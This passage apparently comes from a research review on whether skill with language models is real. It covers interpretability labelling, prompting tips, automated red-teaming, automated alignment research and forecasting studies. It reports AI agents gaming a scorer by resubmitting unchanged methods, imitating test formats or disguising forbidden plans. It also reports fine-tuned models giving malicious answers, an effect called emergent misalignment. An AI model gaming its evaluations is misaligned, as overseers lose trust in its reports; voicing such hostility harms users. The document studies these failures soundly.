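| Strongest for a random direction (33 groups) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Chosen at random (29 groups) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Annotators found patterns in the sentences that most strongly activated random directions as often as in those that most strongly activated neurons. The sentences did resemble one another, and annotators saw far fewer patterns in sentences chosen at random. But the patterns usually changed from one collection of sentences to another. The researchers counted an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across the four collections.

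Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. It represents each sentence as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where similar sentences are close together and each collection of text occupies its own region. The sentences that activate any direction most strongly are at the edge of a collection's region, so they tend to be close together and therefore similar.

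A label for a direction can fit in one place and be useless in another, even when the direction is real in both. Most people in Italy's northernmost towns, which are in the Alps, speak German, so someone who knew only Italy might decide that "north" means "German-speaking". That label would not work in Brazil, where the northernmost towns are in the tropics, near Venezuela and Guyana.

The annotators were another source of error. One reported 23 patterns for 40 directions, while another reported 40 patterns for 25 directions. They did not all look at the same directions, which may explain some of the difference, but a gap this large suggests that some people see patterns much more readily than others.

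Some directions did have a consistent meaning. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as activation rose. Within a single collection, 23 to 30 per cent of the pairs of neuron and word showed such a trend. Only 1.9 per cent of pairs showed it in all four collections, though that is still far more than chance would produce.

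*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) suggests two ways to reduce the risk. One is to draw examples from varied text, so that a pattern has to hold across several sources. The other is to study neurons that help the model predict one particular next word, since their behaviour is more likely to be consistent. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activation in only one kind of text.

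How well a test on held-out passages checks a label depends on which passages are chosen. Someone who labelled neuron 221 "questions about songs" and tested the label on more questions from Quora might well have received a good score, but a test on Wikipedia would have shown the problem within minutes. Labelling can give feedback nearly as fast as red-teaming does if the held-out passages are varied, but without such passages a labeller is as easily misled as the physician in Hogarth's typhoid example.

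A person in that position could easily become more confident without becoming more accurate. This is an inference, because no known study has followed labellers' confidence and accuracy over time, but the experience of Bolukbasi and colleagues supports it. Their first experiments, on one collection of text, convinced them that many neurons had clear meanings, and they changed their minds only when they tried another collection. The design of the Czech experiment on recognising AI-written text would suit this question. Researchers could show held-out scores to a random half of a group of new labellers, then compare the two halves on features that neither had seen.

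### Agreement between raters

Many studies ask people to rate features or labels instead of testing their predictions. Bricken and colleagues tested whether their features were easier to understand than the model's neurons by having a human evaluator score both without knowing which was which. The features scored much higher, and the median neuron scored 0. Hiding the source matters because a researcher who built the autoencoder would like its features to make sense. But only one person scored them, so the study cannot show whether someone with more or less practice would have scored them differently.

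People who rate the same labels can agree closely. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two annotators judged how plausible the descriptions of 40 features were, without seeing each other's ratings. For 92.5 per cent of the features, they agreed on whether the description was good enough. But two people who see the same evidence can make the same mistake, so their agreement does not show that both were good judges. In the BERT study, for example, both annotators saw a pattern in 82 per cent of the random directions.

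Features come out of an automatic process, and no outside record exists of what each one means. Kim and colleagues therefore treat agreement between several machine-written labels as a sign that they are reliable. Because the labels may agree as a result of shared biases, Kim and colleagues also check the labels against several different scores.

Predicting activations from a finished label may need little expertise. In *C²R* (2026), three annotators recruited at a university, with high-school-level English, each made 450 predictions about 30 features. Their answers matched those of a language model on the same task 97.3 per cent of the time. The study did not include experienced labellers, and agreement with the model does not show that the annotators were right about the features. If skill matters at all, it is more likely to matter in writing the label.

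An experienced labeller might do better at that stage by knowing the common mistakes, several of which Kim and colleagues list. Labellers who focus on meaning can miss a shared piece of spelling, such as a prefix. Labellers can also miss a shared topic or tone. Some features have no coherent pattern and should be left unlabelled. The most deceptive case is a pair of features that divide one concept arbitrarily, so that each is active on a different assortment of mathematical terms. Each looks like a good "mathematics" feature until someone compares the two.

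A newcomer could read that list in a couple of minutes, but learning to recognise these problems in real examples may take longer. Kim and colleagues built their system for researchers who already know about such problems, and three experts tried it on a set of 16,384 features. No newcomers took part, so we can't tell from the trial how much the experts' experience helped them.

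## Does the skill last as models change and automated tools improve?

Some of what people learn about handling models stops being useful when a new model comes out. Annotator 3, for example, kept treating informal language as a sign of a human author after o1-pro had begun to write informally. A real skill can also lose its value once a program does the job better for a few dollars.

### Popular prompting tips

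Advice about how to word prompts often spreads untested. *Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton business school, tested some of this advice on GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The researchers used 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, of which people with a PhD in the subject get only 65 per cent right. They asked every question 100 times with each wording, because answers vary between attempts.

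Politeness made almost no difference overall. The researchers compared "Please answer the following question" with "I order you to answer the following question" for both models and at three pass marks: right every time, right at least 90 times in 100, and right in a majority of attempts. Only one of the six comparisons showed a reliable difference, with "Please" ahead by 6.6 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini at the lowest pass mark.

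The wording sometimes mattered a great deal on individual questions. GPT-4o's success rate differed by 61 points between the two openings on one question and by 63 points in the opposite direction on another, and the researchers could not identify a reason. Even a careful comparison of the openings on a single question could therefore give a user a result that was correct for that question but misleading for the next.

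Telling the models how to format their answers helped under a strict standard. When Meincke and colleagues removed that instruction, the share of questions answered correctly all 100 times fell by 8.6 percentage points for GPT-4o and 12.1 for GPT-4o-mini. Removing it made no reliable difference when a model only had to answer a question correctly in a majority of attempts. The instruction seems to have made the models more consistent rather than more knowledgeable. Meincke and colleagues expect its effect to vary between models and settings.

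### Tips that lose their value

Neither of the Wharton models was a reasoning model like o1-pro, which works through a problem before answering. With such models, it might be unnecessary to use one of the best-known tips, telling the model to think step by step. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested this tip on school mathematics problems with three small models. Llama and Qwen are general-purpose models, and Qwen is strong at reasoning. Mathstral specialises in mathematical reasoning. The researchers also tried the older method of showing the model problems with solutions written by people.

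| Model | Problem alone | With "Let's think step by step" | Best result with human-written solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |

(For Qwen, the paper's text gives a best result of 83.4 per cent with human-written solutions, but its table of results includes the higher figure.)

The phrase added 14 points for Llama and about 2 each for Mathstral and Qwen. The stronger models had less room to improve, but that explains only part of the difference, because the phrase also cut a larger share of Llama's errors (43 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for Mathstral and 20 per cent for Qwen). Pushkin and colleagues think models trained on worked solutions already write out their steps, so the reminder adds little.

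Using human-written solutions as examples improved Llama's score but lowered Mathstral's by almost 10 points. The researchers suggest that Mathstral did worse because it imitated the style and format of the examples. With solutions it had generated itself, Mathstral scored up to 83.6 per cent, almost the same as with no examples. Someone who had learned on a model like Llama that examples help would have got worse results from Mathstral by following that rule.

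These models differ in design as well as strength, so the experiment does not follow one product as it improves. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models from the same companies on 195 programming tasks, with three attempts at each. Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average number of tasks GPT-3.5 solved from 82 to 90, but GPT-4o's only from 83 to 85. A longer prompt that showed both correct and incorrect reasoning raised GPT-4o's average to 90. On these figures, worked examples were the better technique for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4o.

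The decline is uncertain. Rudyk and colleagues partly repeated an earlier study that had also given GPT-4o worked examples. On the same 195 tasks, the examples raised its success rate by 3.9 percentage points in the earlier study and 1.3 in the new one. The gain for GPT-3.5 was 4.3 points. If the earlier figure for GPT-4o is more accurate, worked examples helped it almost as much as they helped GPT-3.5. The other companies' models also didn't follow the same pattern. Examples slightly hurt Qwen2 but slightly helped its successor, Qwen2.5.

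Rudyk and colleagues did not test reasoning models themselves, but they describe earlier research that compared GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1-mini. GPT-4o still benefited from elaborate prompts, while reasoning models often did as well or better with a plain instruction. This does not justify a general rule against elaborate prompts. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two techniques for guiding reasoning helped GPT-5-Thinking on a planning task but hurt GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5-mini gave up or asked for clarification more often with them.

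All of these experiments tested tips rather than the people using them, and they show that a fixed list of tips can go out of date. An experienced user might notice when a tip stops working and drop it. The people in the DALL-E experiment adapted their prompts to an unfamiliar generator within 25 minutes. To test whether experience makes this adjustment faster, researchers could give long-standing users and newcomers a model that neither group has tried and measure how quickly each improves.

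### An expert against an optimiser

*Automatic Prompt Engineering with No Task Cues and No Tuning* (2026) points out that when a model changes, someone has to rework the prompts written for the old one. An automatic optimiser can do much of this work. It needs a set of examples with known answers and a way to score the results. It then proposes prompts, runs each one on the examples, and keeps those that score best. Its prompts can go out of date too, but repeating the search takes mostly computer time.

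*The Prompt Report* (2024) describes an early contest between such a program and an expert, the report's lead author, who had written a widely used guide to prompting. The task was to get a model to recognise entrapment, a feeling of having no way out, in posts on a support forum for suicidal people. Trained people had labelled 221 posts. The expert developed his prompts on 121 and kept the other 100 for the final test.

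In the report, each prompt's score is its F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged posts that really express entrapment) and recall (the share of entrapment posts that the model flags).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The expert's first workable prompt flagged every entrapment post (a recall of 1), but only a quarter of its flags were correct (a precision of 0.25), for an F1 of 0.40. After 47 steps and about 20 hours, he had raised F1 to 0.53 on the development posts.

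Part of this improvement came from the expert accidentally pasting a professor's email about the project into the prompt twice. F1 fell to 0.45 when he deleted the second copy, and also when he changed the names in the email. Running the same prompt again could move the score by as much as 0.04, so some of these changes may be partly noise. He had quick feedback, but it gave him little he could understand or use on another task.

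The optimiser, DSPy, searched for 16 rounds. The best resulting prompt scored 0.548 on the test posts, which *The Prompt Report* says was much better than the expert's prompts. That prompt included neither the email nor the expert's instruction to flag only explicit statements of entrapment. Clinical specialists later said that people often express entrapment indirectly, so the instruction had been a mistake.

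This comparison involved only one expert on one task. The expert and the optimiser also used different versions of GPT-4, so some of the optimiser's advantage may have come from the model. The expert had switched to GPT-4-32K because the first model he tried kept giving mental health advice instead of labels. The most successful approach combined the automatic search with revision by a person.

A newer comparison had a more mixed result. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) compared prompts expanded by people with one expanded by an optimiser. The task was to help build an ontology, an organised map of concepts and how they relate. Starting from the same one-line prompt, people wrote about ten lines, using guidelines they had written down while practising the task, and the optimiser wrote about 40. The figures are gains in F1.

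| Model | Gain from people's instructions | Gain from the optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard mode | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The optimiser did far better than people with the first two, but people did better when the model reasoned before answering. The one-line prompt already scored 0.76 in thinking mode, which left less room for improvement, though people still improved on it. With only one task tested, it is hard to know whether people would have the same advantage on others.

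Companies may divide the work between people and automated tools. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the digital bank Nubank in which specialists revise the instructions for a customer-support agent. An optimiser tunes the prompts for a second model, which grades the agent's conversations. Nubank trusts those grades only after human raters have reached a minimum level of agreement with one another.

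### Automated red-teaming

OpenAI's automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, learned by attacking models that were learning to resist it. For one test in *GPT-Red*, researchers took scenarios from the Gray Swan contest, removed the human-written attacks, and had GPT-Red write new ones. On average, its attacks beat the human ones. The researchers caution that people may still find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not consider. The contest's organisers had supplied the scenarios, so this comparison did not test the ability to find them.

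On the easier of ten internal tasks, GPT-Red made about as much progress as GPT-5.5, the model it was built from. It made more progress on the harder ones, much as the stronger teams did in the HackerOne contest.

New models can also quickly make old attacks useless. OpenAI used GPT-Red to help train GPT-5.6, then tried the human-written attacks from the Gray Swan contest on the new model, and all of them failed. This does not show that the people who wrote the attacks have lost their skill, because they had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red was allowed to adapt, and it succeeded in fewer than 4 per cent of attempts.

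### Detecting model text and labelling features

The evidence does not allow a fair comparison between experts and AI models at detecting AI-written text. Gemini 4 Carbon detected a larger share of AI-written texts than the experts in Russell and colleagues' study did, but the experts read different texts by older models, including some written to avoid the clues the experts relied on.

Software may be the practical choice for labelling features, even if a practised person would write better labels. At five minutes per feature, a person would need about 1,365 hours to label a set of 16,384. The agreement between people and a language model in *C²R* was about using finished labels, so it does not show who writes better ones. A fair test would give a practised labeller and a model the same example passages, then score both sets of labels on the same varied, held-out passages.

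### Automated alignment research

The most demanding comparison involves research on how to fix models that misbehave. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) compares automated researchers with 28 people who had an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures in the study. They had up to eight hours to propose a training method and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

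On the other side, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result, and the agent tried again, with access to what the others had found. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's behaviour and perfect behaviour the method closed. It was averaged so that a method had to improve every test to score well. A method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities scored zero.

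The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities. A researcher who had seen such a result might have fixed the problem with a small change, and the agents had many chances to make such changes.

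The agents' score was also the best of about 150 noisy measurements. Suppose, for illustration, that every method on both sides really closes 20 per cent of the gap, and that a typical measurement is off by 3 points (one standard deviation). On average, the best of 150 measurements would be about 28 per cent and the best of four about 23, so the agents would seem to be 5 points ahead even though all the methods were equally good.

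Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their 28 researchers may not represent the strongest in the field. People at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and motivation to develop an idea. The agents' methods improved behaviour on tests the agents had never seen, so the improvement over untrained models was not just luck in scoring. But this doesn't show whether the agents would beat people who could also run experiments.

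In a further experiment, the researchers gave the agents one human idea to start from in each of 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in 30 others. The two sets performed about equally well, which suggests that an experienced person's initial idea adds little once agents can test and revise hundreds of their own. But the agents still drew on experienced people's work, because every run began with a survey of published research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods built on the same kind of published solution.

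### Beating newcomers and beating the best method

Most of the studies in earlier sections compared practitioners with novices. A practitioner can do much better than a novice and still do worse than a program that optimises prompts. Suppose that a newcomer's prompts work 30 per cent of the time, an experienced user's 50 per cent and the program's 70 per cent. The experienced user has real skill, but an employer who already has the program should ask whether she gets better results with it than the newcomer would.

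The evidence on that question is thin and mixed. In *The Prompt Report*, an expert's revisions improved on what the optimiser produced alone. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, experienced researchers' ideas gave the agents no detectable benefit. Neither study gave newcomers the same tool, so the results can't show how much experience adds to it.

People may keep an advantage over automated tools in knowing what to ask for. In Ma and colleagues' study, an automatic rewriter helped novices much less than training did, presumably because it could not identify the requirements they had left out. In *The Prompt Report*, the clinicians knew that entrapment is often implicit, but the prompting expert did not. In both cases the missing knowledge was about the task, and long experience with language models would not necessarily have provided it.

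### Why fast scoring suits people and software

Practice is most likely to produce skill on the tasks that are easiest to automate, because Kahneman and Klein's conditions for human skill are close to what an automated optimiser needs. Fast, clear feedback lets a person correct wrong beliefs before they become habits, and lets an optimiser try hundreds of possibilities and keep the best.

There are exceptions, because a program needs an automatically calculated score, while people can learn from less formal feedback, such as a client's reaction to a logo design. A program also needs enough attempts to find a good answer, which may be impractical when each attempt takes a week.

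A quick score is useful only if it measures the right thing. Participants in Anthropic's jailbreak programme learned to satisfy its automatic grader, and some of Chen and colleagues' agents tried something similar. The researchers confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others imitated the format of the tests or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from these attempts, but the researchers note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

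Feedback is much slower for some alignment problems. Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only when models work on their own for days, and researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. In other cases, people may never learn that an answer is wrong. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automated research on tasks without clear standards could contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss, leaving people confident in a model that is not aligned.

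Research is harder to automate when feedback is slow or missing, but a researcher's years of experience are then also weaker evidence that she would do better than a program. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict whether a method will work before anyone runs it, so that researchers can reserve long experiments for the most promising ideas.

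## Can people who handle models well predict how models will behave in new experiments?

No known study has tested whether people who are good at prompting or red-teaming can also predict the results of new experiments on language models. The closest studies asked AI researchers or members of the public for such predictions, and most scores were poor. None compared experienced users with novices, so they show that the predictions are hard but not whether experience helps.

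Predicting experimental results is the closest available test of whether skill at handling models transfers to judging alignment and risk. The predictions concern the same models that practitioners handle every day, and they can be checked within days or months, unlike forecasts of catastrophe. The main difference from hands-on work is that forecasters have to commit before seeing any results. A red-teamer can try 500 attacks and keep the one that works, which takes much less foresight than naming that attack in advance.

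### Which research idea will work better?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 researchers to compare pairs of ideas from recent AI papers. For example, they might read about two ways of jailbreaking a model and predict which would succeed more often on a set of standard tests. The papers had already tested both ideas, but the descriptions left out the results. Five researchers judged each pair, spending about nine minutes on it and writing down their reasons. Guessing would give the right answer half the time.

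The majority verdict was right on 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9 per cent. With so few pairs, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35 to 63 per cent, so the researchers may have had some skill that the test was too small to detect.

Wen and colleagues also report a score of 60 per cent for the best researcher on each topic, which they treat as a ceiling for human performance. But they chose the best researchers by their scores on the same pairs. If five people tossed coins to judge nine pairs (the average number per topic), the best of them would typically get about 6.2 right, or 69 per cent. The researchers agreed with one another somewhat more often than coin-tossers would, which lowers the expected figure a little, but a best score of 60 per cent is still no evidence that anyone was skilled.

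The study measured experience by publications and citations, not by hands-on work with models. The researchers had written 18.6 papers on average, and 68 per cent had published on the topic they judged. The study had no novice group. Sixteen students checked the test items against the original papers, but they saw the answers and made no predictions.

The researchers may have done poorly partly because they relied on a misleading cue. They often favoured the more mathematically complex idea when it was the worse one, much as the nonexperts in Russell and colleagues' study took fancy words as a sign of AI writing.

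The descriptions did contain useful cues. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 further on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier comparisons and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system was right on 29 of the researchers' 45 pairs (64.4 per cent), seven more than the researchers, and on 77 per cent of the full set of 1,585. Without the training, GPT-4.1 was right only about half the time. Luck could partly explain the system's lead over the researchers, but it cannot explain the system's accuracy on the full set.

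Some of that success may have come from quirks in how authors describe their ideas. Wen and colleagues tested for this but could not rule it out. They also tried the system on 33 comparisons involving unpublished ideas, and it got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

No researcher could get as much direct feedback as the system did. Each unpublished idea took 103 hours on average to carry out, so someone who did nothing else for 2,000 hours a year would see about 19 results a year and need about 300 years to see 6,000. Reading about other people's results is much faster, but readers usually learn the outcome along with the idea, so they don't find out what they would have predicted.

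### A result that surprised researchers

In 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published a result that few people seem to have expected. They fine-tuned several models, or trained them further, on a small dataset of 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that had a security flaw the user was not told about. Afterwards, when asked questions unrelated to code, the models sometimes gave malicious answers, such as praise for Nazis or claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the fine-tuned models gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9 per cent on a larger set.

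The researchers found this by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. The model they had trained for that study rated its own alignment at 40 out of 100. To check whether it was misaligned, they first asked it for a napalm recipe, and it refused. They discovered the malicious answers only when they asked harmless questions, such as what to do when bored. Asking for something forbidden is an obvious first test for a red-teamer, but here it wrongly suggested that the model was safe.

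Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who did not know the results. The respondents read a long list of possible experiments and outcomes, with the real ones mixed in, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *On Emergent Misalignment*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces the posts in which Evans described the survey.

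In his description, Evans does not give the number of respondents, their ratings or their hands-on experience with models, and he mentions no novices. Mixing real outcomes with invented ones was a good idea because it lets us compare how surprising respondents found each kind. Their expectations were misleading if they found the real outcomes more surprising, but they may just have been unsure if they found everything surprising. We cannot tell from his summary which of these happened.

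When the paper came out, a number of people on Twitter replied that the result was obvious, but Evans could point to researchers in the survey who had not expected it. One commentator, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted the result and was still surprised. But thezvi notes that Fraser had predicted only that changing some of a model's preferences would change others in unpredictable ways. Many other results would have fitted that prediction equally well.

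A few predictions from that week were specific enough to check. Janus, a pseudonymous commentator who had not yet read the paper, expected stronger models to show a stronger effect. Fraser suggested that the fine-tuning might be reversing the training OpenAI had used to make GPT-4o behave well. If so, base models should not show the effect, because they have not had such training. When thezvi discussed the paper with Claude 3.7, it put the chance that base models would show the effect at 85 per cent.

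Two months later, *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) reported that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in GPT-4o and that it did appear in base models. Janus and Claude had been right, and Fraser's suggestion looked doubtful. Three predictions cannot show who has foresight, because each question had only two or three likely answers. Nobody kept a full record of the predictions people made that week, so we cannot know how many equally confident ones were wrong.

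The survey also covered an unusually hard case, a discovery that had surprised the team, who wanted to know whether it would surprise others. Researchers who failed to predict it might still be good at predicting the results of ordinary experiments.

### Predicting misalignment from the training data

Evans ended his talk with a list of open problems, which included predicting such behaviour in advance. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, have since turned this problem into a test with more than 5,000 questions. (They are a different team from the one that tested automated alignment researchers.) Each question names a model, a dataset for fine-tuning it, and a type of failure such as deception. The forecaster estimates the probability that the fine-tuning will meaningfully increase that failure. The researchers compare this forecast with the results of running the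 fine-tuning, which they measured with multiple-choice questions.

One measure of the forecasters' accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gave a higher estimate to a case in which the failure increased than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models, asked directly, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Models asked to forecast the effect of training on themselves did worse than chance.

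A more structured method reached 0.80. An AI agent read the dataset and reported any harmful patterns in it, and a model then rated how strongly and how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour. A simple formula combined these ratings with how often that type of failure had appeared in earlier experiments and how the target model behaved before fine-tuning. The method's average squared error was 0.134. Failures increased in about 22 per cent of test cases, so always answering "22 per cent" would give an error of about 0.172 (0.22 × 0.78).

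Chen and colleagues compared only automated forecasters, so nobody knows how an experienced person would score. In their analysis, the choice of dataset explained more of the variation in outcomes than the choice of model did. If that holds generally, someone who reads training data carefully could predict outcomes better than someone with a good feel for how a particular model talks.

Even a careful reader could miss a detail that affects an experiment's result. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models into misalignment, then found that a few good examples seemed to reverse it almost at once. Much of this depended on the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths and kept the meaning the same, they could push the models into misalignment and back repeatedly. A prediction that the reversal would not last would have been wrong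 for the first version of the experiment and right for the second.

### From one answer to the next

Ordinary users make simpler predictions when they decide what to trust a chatbot with. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 such judgments from people recruited online. Each person estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in subjects such as mathematics, law and literature.

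The researchers used these judgments to train BERT to predict when people would change their minds. They then estimated what people would have believed about eight real models, and compared those beliefs with the models' actual answers. For a single question, the score is

score = y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b)

Here b is the estimated chance of a correct answer, and y is 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. α is how much it matters to doubt a wrong answer, relative to trusting a right one. It is 1 for someone who relies on the model when at least 50 per cent confident, and 99 for someone who relies on it only when at least 99 per cent confident. The table shows average scores for three of the models, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

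| Model | Both errors matter equally (α = 1) | Trusting a wrong answer is far worse (α = 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models in the first column and the worst in the second. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, but the difference in the second column is small. When α is 99, almost all the weight falls on questions the model got wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those questions. On average, people expected too much of both GPT-4 and Alpaca, a much weaker model: they would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62 per cent chance on the questions it failed and Alpaca roughly 61 per cent.

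Some of the errors came from reasoning that works well for predicting people. Llama-2 solved a problem about household saving but then failed at basic arithmetic. It also tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed on another that was almost identical. A person who could do the first task in each pair could normally do the second.

The study cannot show whether regular users have learned to expect this unevenness, because Vafa and colleagues modelled people as a group and did not compare frequent users with others. The model was also unnamed, so someone who knew GPT-4's weaknesses could not have used that knowledge. The researchers acknowledge that people may differ in how they generalise and may improve as they come to understand the models.

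In an older game, *A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge*, Carlini (2023) asked visitors to his website to estimate the chance that one particular model, GPT-4, could do each of 28 tasks, such as finding the best move in a chess position. The score for each task was the log-loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the player gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better, and a player who answered "50 per cent" every time would score 0.69.

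On Carlini's results page, where lower scores are better, always answering "50 per cent" would score 0.69. The other players averaged 1.40 across all 28 tasks, and their average was better than 0.69 on only two: naming the capital of France and a calculus problem.

Most players may still have been right, because log-loss heavily penalises confident wrong answers. Suppose that eight players in ten give a 90 per cent chance to what happens and the other two give it 0.1 per cent. The eight score 0.11 each and the two score 6.9 each, so the average is 1.47. The game therefore shows that at least some players were badly overconfident. It did not divide players by experience, and Carlini warns that current models probably behave very differently from GPT-4 at its launch.

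### Do experienced people know the limits of their skill?

A practitioner who predicts badly can still be a good adviser if she knows which questions to decline. The best-known evidence on whether practitioners know this concerns a different judgment, how much AI speeds up their own work. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial with 16 experienced software developers. The developers listed 246 tasks on projects they already worked on and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for.

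Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut their working time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Even the smallest slowdown in the interval is more than 20 points from what they believed after the trial.

This is why METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than the slowdown itself. When METR asked outside experts for predictions, they also expected AI to save time.

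The developers had good feedback on whether their code worked, but they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. Like the user who adds "think carefully" to every prompt, they could not make the comparison. They were also experts in software, not necessarily in AI tools. Their years of professional experience did not protect them from the error, but the trial does not show whether long practice with AI would have.

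METR (2026) repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones.

| Developers | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the second trial, the ten returning developers saved about as much time as the original group had wrongly believed they were saving earlier in 2025. This does not show that anyone had become a better judge of how much time AI saved, because the tools had improved. A developer who always believed that AI saved her 20 per cent of her time would have been wrong in the first trial and about right in the second.

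The new estimates are also unreliable, and both intervals include no effect. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR therefore thinks the real saving was probably larger than it estimated, but describes the data as very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, reaches a speed-up of 20 per cent by deliberately choosing assumptions that favour high values, and does not present it as a best guess.

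Meanwhile, people's estimates of how much AI speeds them up have risen a lot. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR suspects that they had the earlier trial in mind. If so, their caution came from a published experiment rather than from using the tools, and they could be too cautious now that the tools are better.

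Users also misjudge how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted that they would use it for 20 per cent of easy tasks, but the actual rate was 38 per cent.

Knowing more about AI may even make people worse at judging their own performance. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from an American law school admission test with the help of AI. They got about three more right than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by about four. People with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people had similar results. Participants could earn extra money for assessing themselves accurately, according to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

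Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests in HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI. The measure may also have captured confidence as well as knowledge. AI literacy questionnaires usually ask people to rate themselves, and someone who rates their knowledge generously may do the same for their answers. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) adds to this doubt, because students' ratings of their own AI skills did not predict how they used a model or how well they did on a science task. The overestimation finding is therefore stronger evidence about people who call themselves knowledgeable than about people who have demonstrated skill on a test.

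### Are the predictions too hard for everyone?

Experience might help with prediction even though experienced people score badly. If everyone fails a task, as in Anthropic's jailbreak programme, the results cannot show who is more skilled. This is a good defence of the researchers who did not expect emergent misalignment.

It is less convincing for the pairs of research ideas, because the trained system's 77 per cent shows that the outcomes were partly predictable from the descriptions. The researchers' experience had not taught them to predict well enough for any skill to show in 45 pairs, which is evidence against claims of strong foresight based on a publication record. The researchers may still have been better than novices, who can do worse than chance. If novices were even more impressed by complicated mathematics, they might have got 40 per cent right, and the researchers' 49 per cent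 would then be a real advantage.

In the METR trial, by contrast, the developers' speed was predictable in principle. They could have learned how AI affected it by timing comparable tasks with and without AI. They misjudged it because they lacked this feedback, which more years of ordinary work would not have supplied.

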